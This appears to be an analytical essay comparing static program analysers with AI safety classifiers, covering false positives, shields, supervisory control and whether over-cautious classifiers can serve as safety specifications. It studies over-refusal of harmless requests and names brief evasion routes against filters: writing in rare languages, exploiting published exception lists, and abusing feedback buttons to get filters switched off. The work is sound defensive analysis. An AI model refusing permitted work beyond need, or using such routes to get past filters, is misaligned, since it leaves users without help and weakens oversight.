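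Its developers limited it to one family of control programs, the kind used in fly-by-wire aircraft. Each program reads its sensors, calculates, sends out commands, waits for the next clock tick and repeats. Another tool generates most of the code from control engineers' diagrams. The programs never request extra memory while running, and they use pointers, which often cause trouble for analysers, in only one simple way.

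Blanchet and colleagues began with a program from this family that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that every alarm was false. They traced sample alarms back through the code to find where the analyser lost precision. Sometimes a calculation was too loose or a jump in a loop was too large. In other cases the proof needed a fact that the analyser could not express, and specialists had to design a new kind of approximation. One of these, the octagon, limits the sum and the difference of two variables. If j is always i + 1, then with separate intervals for i and j the analyser may conclude that j − i can be 0, while with an octagon it can record that the difference is always 1. A single improvement typically removed dozens of false alarms, and sometimes hundreds.

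The main program had 132,000 lines of C code and about 10,000 variables that persist throughout its run. The original analyser raised 1,200 false alarms on it, while the refined one raised 11, or 3 on some versions of the program. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2005) later reported proofs for large programs of this type with no false alarms, after a few hours of computation.

Blanchet and colleagues mention more than 100,000 operations that an analyser would have to check. Out of 100,000 operations, the 1,200 alarms give a false-positive rate of about 1%, and the 11 give a rate of about 0.01%. But if the program has no errors, every alarm is false, so precision is zero both before and after this hundredfold improvement, which is an extreme case of the base-rate problem.

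Reducing false alarms saves labour because someone has to rule out each remaining alarm by hand. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that a 5% rate of false alarms on a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years to clear. They don't say how much total work went into fitting the analyser, which eight authors did during parts of the year and a half before they presented it in June 2003. The analyser took 1 hour and 40 minutes on an ordinary PC to check the largest program, or 40 minutes when it reused a list of helpful octagons from an earlier run.

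Users can adapt Astrée to another program in the same family by changing a few settings, but *AstréeA*, a paper on a related analyser, predicts that other families of applications will need new approximations. The guarantee depends on ranges that engineers supply for the sensor readings. These ranges resemble a threat model, since the proof covers every input within them and none outside.

### Tools that gave up soundness

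Most programmers use analysers that make no such promise. A prominent example is Coverity, which researchers turned into a commercial product in 2002. By the end of 2009 it had about 700 customers and more than a billion lines of code under licence. Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010), in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, explain that it looks for as many serious errors as possible without trying to prove that none remain. It can therefore skip code that causes many false alarms or is hard to analyse, including whole files. When its developers had to choose, they typically preferred raising fewer false alarms to finding more bugs.

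Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015) write in *In Defense of Soundiness* that they know of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that avoids deliberately unsound choices. Their standard example is `eval`, a JavaScript command that runs a piece of text as code. A sound analyser that can't work out the text has to assume that the command could do anything, which makes the rest of the analysis useless. Practical tools often assume that `eval` does nothing.

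"In Defense of Soundiness" calls an analyser "soundy" if it treats most of a language soundly and makes specific, well-understood exceptions. The paper mainly argues that researchers should state these exceptions and measure how much they matter, since a proof that excludes `eval` covers few large JavaScript programs. Astrée avoids this problem because the programs it analyses do not use such troublesome features.

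Facebook's RacerD looks for errors that arise when parts of a program run at the same time. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) reports that RacerD's developers first planned to prove that programs had no such errors, but gave this up because engineers rewriting part of the Android app needed help sooner. They proved instead that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of the tool reports only real errors. RacerD led to more than 2,500 fixes in the year to March 2018. The only observed misses on Android in that year were three errors that it failed to report because of mistakes in its implementation.

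### When developers stop reading

Companies that sell or run analysers usually define the false-positive rate as the share of reports that are false, or 100% minus the precision. Bessey and colleagues found that rates above 30% easily cause problems. People start to ignore the tool, overlook real errors among the false reports, and dismiss complicated reports as false, which lowers trust further. Coverity aimed for less than 20% in its established checks. The order of the reports also matters, since about three false reports at the start can be enough to put people off.

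Google's limit on false alarms depends on what they interrupt, according to Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018) in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*. During code review, when a colleague reads a change before it enters the shared code, up to 10% of a check's reports may be false. If the "Not useful" clicks on a check exceed this limit, the team switches it off until its author improves it. A check that can stop a program from building must never do so when the code is correct. Sadowski and colleagues initially chose the 10% "somewhat arbitrarily", but say that it suits developers and matches the limit at other companies.

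They count a report as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no action after seeing it, even if the error is real. About once a week, someone complained that a check for misuse of a text-formatting function was wrong, though the check was right every time. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to explain which symbols the function accepts.

A low rate of false reports isn't enough to make developers act. Facebook first ran its analyser Infer overnight and assigned the results to developers. The team believed it had reduced false reports to under 20%, but developers fixed almost none of the 20 to 30 errors they were assigned. When Infer posted the same kind of report during code review, they fixed more than 70%. The developers explained that a report about old code interrupts other work and may not be relevant to the person who receives it.

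Google had a similar experience with FindBugs, a Java analyser. In a company-wide effort in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 of its warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%. Many of the warnings were correct but not worth the time to fix.

Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 20 developers, 16 of them from one large company. All 20 considered the tools beneficial, but they named false positives and the presentation of warnings among the obstacles to using them. Nineteen had struggled to understand the results. One developer said a tool produced so many warnings that he gave up as soon as he saw them. These interviews support the companies' accounts of why people stop reading warnings, but they don't establish a specific limit on false positives, such as 10% or 30%.

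### Sorting alarms without losing the guarantee

A team that keeps using a sound analyser can try to sort its alarms before anyone reads them, and language models are an obvious candidate because they can read code. Whether the soundness guarantee still holds depends on what happens to the alarms the model classifies as false.

If the team deletes the alarms that a model dismisses, it loses the soundness guarantee. Suppose an analyser raises 1,200 alarms, of which one is real, and a model dismisses 95% of false alarms and 5% of real ones. Engineers then have about 60 alarms to read, but there is a one in 20 chance that the model has dismissed the real one. Distefano and colleagues note that filtering by simple rules also reduces false alarms at the risk of missing bugs.

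Ranking the alarms keeps all of them, but bugs can still be missed if no one reads to the end of the list. Facebook's security analyser, Zoncolan, instead posts the most reliable kinds of alarm directly to the programmer, sends less certain ones to a security engineer on duty, and leaves the rest on a master list that security engineers can search. This also keeps every alarm, but it can delay a fix until after the code is in use.

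A model can also help the analyser prove that an alarm is false. In the loop example, it could suggest 10 as an upper bound, which the analyser would check and accept. If it suggested 1.5, the check would give 1.5/2 + 1 = 1.75, which exceeds 1.5, so the analyser would reject the suggestion and keep the alarm. A bad suggestion wastes computing time but can't hide an error. Blanchet and colleagues rely on the same principle when they reuse an old list of octagons after a program has changed. A developer could similarly let a model propose proofs for a certified filter's undecided prompts, but the filter would keep its guarantee only if a sound verifier checked each proof.

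### How far the comparison with safety filters holds

Harm lacks the exact definition that division by zero has. Bessey and colleagues describe a programmer who insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one place past the end of an array. Anyone could check the standard and see that he was wrong, but no such document settles whether a question about lock-picking is harmful. The developers of Astrée could also treat ten years without a failure as evidence that the alarms were false. The developer of a filter can collect requests that reviewers consider benign, but the reliability of that collection depends on the reviewers' judgement.

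An engineer can inspect the code and dismiss an analyser's alarm, but a user usually can't overrule a filter's block. Filters should therefore be compared with Google's rule for checks that stop a build, which allows no false reports on correct code. Filters can't meet even the looser limits when harmful requests are rare. The table shows the false-positive rate a filter would need if it caught every harmful request and one request in 10,000 were harmful.

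| Limit for static analysers | Share of reports that may be false | False-positive rate a filter would need |
|---|---|---|
| Coverity, level that causes problems | 30% | 0.0043% |
| Coverity, target for established checks | below 20% | below 0.0025% |
| Google, code review | 10% | 0.0011% |
| Google, checks that stop a build | 0% | 0% |

Under the same assumption, most of the flags from Anthropic's two-stage weapons filter were false. Analysers can do better because large programs contain many real errors. Even so, the limits in the table don't transfer directly to chatbot users. A programmer sees both correct and false reports from the same tool and can learn to value it, but for a user who asks only harmless questions, every flag is false. How often refusals interrupt that user's work therefore matters more than the share of all flags that are false.

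Programmers also rarely try to hide their bugs from an analyser, so Coverity can skip a difficult file and lose only the errors in it. If a filter skipped messages in a rare language, attackers would write in that language. The published list of exceptions that Livshits and colleagues ask for would help programmers, but a similar list for a filter would show attackers how to get past it. The rule in Anthropic's 2025 classifiers against teaching the model any cipher is closer to the sound treatment of `eval`, because it treats content that the filter can't interpret as potentially harmful. Attackers could also abuse a button like Google's "Not useful" by clicking it to get an effective filter switched off.

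The comparison with program analysis is most useful for understanding how developers can reduce false positives. Each refinement of Astrée tightened its approximation and kept the analysis provably sound, so it removed false alarms without the risk of missing an error. A tighter proof method does the same for a certified filter that blocks whatever it can't certify. Retraining a filter doesn't give this guarantee. When Anthropic redesigned its 2025 classifiers, the filter flagged different requests, and only new attacks could reveal what it now let through.

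Astrée's developers could also expect the next program in the family to resemble the last one. A filter for a bank's customer-service assistant might be in a similar position, since most customers ask about a few subjects. A general chatbot receives requests on every subject, and removing false positives on biology questions does little for people who ask about computer security.

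## Can an over-cautious classifier serve as a specification?

A false alarm from a static analyser takes up a programmer's time, and a false positive from a filter leaves a user without an answer. A false positive does more damage when the classifier serves as a specification, because every system that has to meet the specification must then treat the same safe case as unsafe. Some researchers accept this in exchange for a proof, and others doubt that the proof is worth much.

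### Staying well inside the safe set

Let S be the set of all safe outputs, and A the set that the classifier accepts. If A lies entirely inside S, it is called an inner approximation of S, and any system proven to produce only outputs in A is safe. False positives, the outputs in S but outside A, don't affect this argument, so it holds even for a classifier that rejects half of all harmless outputs.

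Control engineers reason this way about physical systems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a hot-water tank that must never run dry or exceed its capacity of 100 litres. A controller that provably keeps the level between 10 and 90 litres meets this requirement. This leaves some of the tank unused, but nobody has to work out exactly how close to the brim the water can safely come.

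*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar reasoning for advanced AI. Its scheme combines a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that uses the model to check the system against the specification. One suggestion is to write the specification using "conservative" conditions that are sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as the AI having no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. A specification written in logic can also contain neural networks that recognise concepts nobody can define by hand, which is the role of a safety classifier here. The paper ranks kinds of specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked, and places this approach at level 4, where level 7 would encode everything that people want.

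Over-caution can also make it more plausible that A lies inside S. Recognising that a question is about biology is easier than judging whether the answer could help someone build a weapon, so a filter that blocks nearly the whole subject, as Fable 5's did at launch, needs little accuracy on the harder task. Anthropic makes the related argument that, with its safety margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that were probably harmless anyway.

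### The premise that a certificate does not establish

The argument fails if A contains even one unsafe output that the system might produce. So the classifier must have no false negatives among all possible outputs, including those nobody has thought of.

A robustness certificate establishes much less, because it covers only the texts an attacker could make from one harmful example. Harmful texts not covered by any certificate may still be in A. If a developer certifies a billion harmful texts of 100 tokens each against the replacement of up to five tokens, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the certificates cover at most about 10⁴⁰ of the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of that length. Nearly all the others are gibberish, but they include every harmful text that differs from all the examples in more than five places. A certificate also shows only that a label is stable, so it can certify a benign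 label on instructions for making a nerve agent.

An inner approximation starts from what is known to be safe and forbids the rest, whereas a definition built from known examples of harm allows whatever does not resemble them. The box that Kezins and colleagues drew for the GPT-2 filter contained 83% of the harmful test texts, and several smaller boxes contained only about 61%. Their most inclusive definition, the bell-shaped distributions for the Llama filter, captured up to 97%. A system free to produce anything outside these regions could still produce 3% to 39% of the harmful test texts.

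A developer might settle for a classifier whose accepted outputs are almost always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound for a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step: over n steps, the system meets its specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The same formula applies to a classifier if each accepted output is unsafe with probability at most ε, whatever came before. If ε is one in 10,000, the probability that all accepted outputs are safe is at least about 90% for 1,000 outputs and about 37% for 10,000.

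Even this requires ε to stay the same after the developer starts using the classifier as a target. Suppose that one in a million accepted answers is harmful when a model writes normally. If the developer then trains the model to please users while staying inside A, and harmful answers please some users, the training will make those answers more common. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate, especially for a system that is good at planning. Rejecting more outputs reduces the problem only if the additional rejections include the unsafe ones.

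### When doing nothing satisfies the rule

A classifier that rejects every output has an empty accepted set A. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the premise holds, and a system that produces nothing satisfies the specification. The proof is valid, but the specification is vacuous and the system is useless. Xie and colleagues' rule that a car must decelerate at stop signs has the same weakness, since a car that brakes constantly satisfies it.

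Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which state that something good eventually does. Alshiekh and colleagues define a safety property as one whose every violation becomes irreparable after some finite time. If a tank must never overflow, for example, nothing that happens after an overflow can undo the violation. A liveness property such as "the user eventually gets an answer" cannot be violated in finite time, because the answer may still come. The rule that a system may produce only outputs in a permitted set A is a safety property, so it needs a separate requirement that useful outputs get through.

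The companion requirement that harmless questions get answered need not be a liveness property in the strict sense. "Every harmless question gets an answer within ten seconds" is formally a safety property, because a violation is visible after ten seconds. "At least 99% of harmless questions get an answer" is a third kind of property, because it describes a population of questions and a single conversation cannot show whether it holds.

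Dalrymple and colleagues give examples of specifications that require a system to be useful as well as safe. Their specification for a machine that makes DNA requires it to reject sequences that could be used to make pathogens, and to identify and accept sequences with beneficial uses. Their specification for translating a program from one language to another requires the new program to do the same job as the old one and to be free of certain security flaws. An empty program would have no security flaws, but it would not do the old program's job.

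### Supervisors that forbid as little as possible

Supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham introduced in the 1980s for systems such as factories, includes permissiveness in the definition of the problem. *Secure Recovery Procedure for Manufacturing Systems using Synchronizing Automata and Supervisory Control* (2020) describes the task as finding a supervisor that enforces the specification while restricting the system as little as possible. A supervisor can prevent some events, such as the start of a machine, but not others, such as a breakdown. If a breakdown could take the system outside the specification, the supervisor has to prevent an earlier step that makes this possible.

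There is always a single least restrictive solution, though it may allow nothing at all. If two supervisors each enforce the specification, the combined set of event sequences they allow is also acceptable. Any sequence in the combined set belongs to one of the original sets, and an uncontrollable event keeps the system inside that original set and therefore inside the combined one. Combining all the acceptable solutions gives the largest. The supervisor must also be nonblocking, which means that the system can always still complete its task. A supervisor that forbids everything fails this test unless doing nothing counts as completing the task.

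Alshiekh and colleagues apply these ideas to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. They add a shield, which either gives the program a list of permitted actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. In the tank example, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, the outflow is 0 to 1 litre a second, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at the fastest inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres, which could raise the level from 94 to 100.

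To build the shield, an algorithm assumes the worst inflow and outflow the model allows at every step and finds every state from which the controller can still avoid a violation. The shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to lead to such states. The controller always has at least one permitted action.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield forbids an action only when it must. For every forbidden action, some environment consistent with the model might later violate the specification whatever the program did next. The shield is therefore minimally restrictive relative to the model, although it may still be over-cautious about the real tank. If the real inflow never exceeded 1 litre a second, opening the valve at 96 litres would be safe. An engineer who measured the inflow and corrected the model could permit this without weakening the proof, much as the developers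 of Astrée removed false alarms by refining their approximations.

Later work makes these requirements more precise. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that correctness and minimal interference often conflict, and defines the ideal shield as a correct one that interferes only where every correct shield would. Such a shield does not interfere with an agent that already behaves correctly. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers models whose probabilities are uncertain. It requires that every permitted action lead to a state where the shield still permits some action, however the environment behaves within that uncertainty.

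A developer can also choose how much risk the shield tolerates. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent on slippery ground near lava with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and the threshold determines how far from the lava the shield keeps the agent. In a second test, the agent must avoid being caught, and the shield guards against the pursuer's worst-case behavior. The paper reports that this caution helped the agent, which could focus on learning its task instead of learning by trial and error how to avoid capture.

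These methods do not reduce a safety classifier's false positives. Even the least restrictive shield enforcing the rule "produce only what the classifier accepts" blocks every harmless answer the classifier rejects. Unlike the tank, harm has no exact rule or model that engineers can check, so developers have to use tests to estimate how many harmless answers a classifier blocks.

### When several cautious checks apply at once

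An operator may use separate classifiers for weapons, malware, privacy and fraud. If an output has to satisfy all of them, the accepted set is the intersection of their accepted sets, so adding a classifier cannot let more unsafe outputs through. But the combination also rejects every harmless output that any one classifier rejects. Ten classifiers that each reject 1% of harmless outputs together reject between 1% and 10% of them, or 9.6% if their errors are independent. Classifiers for different subjects probably make their mistakes on different outputs, which would put the total near the upper end.

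Several checks together can also make a task impossible, even when each check alone leaves a way to complete it. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) describes factory controllers built from one supervisor per requirement. Each supervisor is nonblocking and as permissive as its requirement allows, but together they may block the system.

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant has to send test results to another clinic. One check lets patient data leave only in encrypted form, and another rejects any message it cannot read. The assistant can satisfy either check alone but not both, because the second check cannot read encrypted messages.

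The remedy in the factory case is a coordinator, an extra supervisor that steers the system away from such dead ends. In the hospital, a coordinator could stop the assistant from starting a transfer it cannot finish, but it could not make the transfer possible, because a coordinator only adds restrictions. To allow the transfer, someone would have to change a requirement, for instance by letting the filter read the message before encryption.

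### The dispute over formal guarantees

Supporters of formal guarantees believe that testing cannot adequately show that the most capable systems are safe. Max Tegmark, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, says in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence should be illegal without at least quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Formal verification showed that the Perseverance Mars lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but by one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. He also doubts that anyone will soon be able to model harm to people. One of the most advanced cell simulations, in 2022, covered 20 minutes in the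 life of a single minimal cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Using a classifier as the specification avoids the need to simulate a body, but it does not answer Dickson's objection, because the proof would show only that the outputs lie in A. The step from A to actual safety would still rest on tests. His example of misinformation raises a further difficulty, since a developer cannot know in advance who will use a chatbot's answer or for what, and even a true statement can mislead out of context. Whether a text belongs in S may therefore depend on its reader. If S includes only texts that nobody could misuse, it is very small, and any A inside it must be very small too.

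A reply to Dickson's post objects that he attacks a stronger proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues make. Their paper does propose, among other things, DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a list of sequences but no simulation of human bodies. However, the paper's longer DNA example also asks for a check that the risk of any harmful application of a sequence stays below a set bound, and Dickson's criticism applies to that. The narrower proposal is much more feasible, but a list of known pathogens gives no protection against a new one.

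Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of the criticism. They argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is a good reason to write down even imperfect specifications, but it doesn't make a particular classifier accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a position between the two in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and, like Dalrymple and colleagues, favours a mixture of approaches, but he says many papers claim substantially too much for it.

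Companies that run filters weigh the drawbacks of a refusal against the harm it prevents. Anthropic says it accepted many false positives on biology questions because misuse could be catastrophic, and its help page describes the goal as blocking only genuinely risky requests. Supporters of proofs can reply that this weighing depends on probabilities of disaster that nobody has measured. But Dalrymple and colleagues also worry about the "safety tax", the burden that leads developers to skip a safety measure. They hope developers can reuse specifications and methods of proof, so that each new system takes less work to check. Reuse would not spare users from refusals, which they would face again with each system that met the same over-cautious specification.

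### When the caution is acceptable

Whether an over-cautious specification is acceptable depends partly on what happens to the outputs it rejects, so the guarantee has to cover the fallback. If an unfiltered weaker model answers the rejected requests, the system's outputs no longer all lie in A, and safety depends on that model being unable to do serious harm. The loss from a false positive, like the penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule, is small when the fallback is nearly as good as the rejected output and large when there is no fallback.

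A developer should also set a minimum level of permissiveness and test for it. A modest minimum takes few prompts to test. If a filter passes all of 299 harmless prompts chosen at random from a subject, the developer can be 95% confident that it passes at least 99% of such prompts. For a minimum of 95%, 59 prompts are enough. Each important subject needs its own test, because a filter can reject nearly everything in one subject and still have a good average.

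A minimum pass rate for harmless questions may conflict with the safety certificates, because a filter cannot pass a harmless question that an attacker could have made from a certified harmful one. A developer who sets a minimum will discover any such conflict and have to choose between the two requirements, while one who proves only the safety requirement may never notice it.

It also matters who is harmed by false positives. An operator who chooses a strict check for its own staff can see the lost work and loosen the check. When the check harms people who had no say in it, such as patients waiting for a drug that researchers could not study, the developer may never hear about the harm. A public floor for each subject gives these people a standard to cite.

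Finally, a proof covers only the outputs that go through the check. Programmers stop reading warnings from tools that raise too many false alarms, and operators can switch off a filter. Suppose a strict check misses one unsafe action in 1,000, but operators find it so disruptive that they switch it off for 20% of tasks. Suppose also that a looser check misses one in 50, and operators switch it off for 2% of tasks. If unsafe actions are equally common in all tasks, 20.1% of them get past the strict check and 4.0% get past the looser one.

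### A chemistry filter

A classifier could define which chemistry answers a general chatbot may give, to prevent help with chemical weapons. It can send rejected requests to a weaker model, so a student whose question about reaction rates is rejected probably loses little. The developer has to test what the weaker model can do, since no proof covers its answers. Anthropic says only that its fallback model cannot help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 could.

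If a specification required a filter to allow at least 95% of harmless questions at each level of chemistry, Sharma and colleagues' 2025 filter would have passed on general exam questions but failed on graduate-level ones, about a quarter of which it wrongly blocked. Nearly all of the wrongful blocks would affect people who ask the harder questions. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A specification that excludes everything about toxins would also exclude that research.

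Chemists might also switch to another company's model, and so might attackers. The filter still helps if the other models are too weak to assist with weapons, but if one of them is just as capable, the filter mainly inconveniences chemists. An over-cautious classifier can therefore be a reasonable specification for a general chatbot with a good fallback, if no equally capable unfiltered model is available. It would be a poor one for a product sold to laboratories, whose harmless requests are often close to harmful ones. Those users need the classifier to accept more requests, perhaps after the developer has verified who they are.

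### An agent that may halt

Suppose an AI agent carries out long tasks on a company's computers. A classifier checks each action before the agent takes it, and the agent halts if the classifier rejects it. If halting is always allowed, the agent can satisfy the specification by doing nothing, so the floor has to apply to the share of tasks it completes. If the classifier wrongly rejects 0.05% of actions and its errors are independent, an agent that takes 200 actions per task fails to finish 9.5% of its tasks. The company can switch the check off if too many tasks fail, so a low completion rate is a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

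Halting may also be unsafe. An agent moving customer records between databases could stop after deleting the old copies and before finishing the new ones. A check that judges each action separately could approve every deletion and then reject the next write. The check has to look ahead, like the shield on the water tank, and allow a deletion only when the new copy is complete. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. The proof then has to cover a shorter period, but the system still needs a safe way to stop. For systems that cannot simply stop, such as a self-driving car in traffic, they recommend a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. The backup needs its own specification, which it must not be able to meet by rejecting every action.
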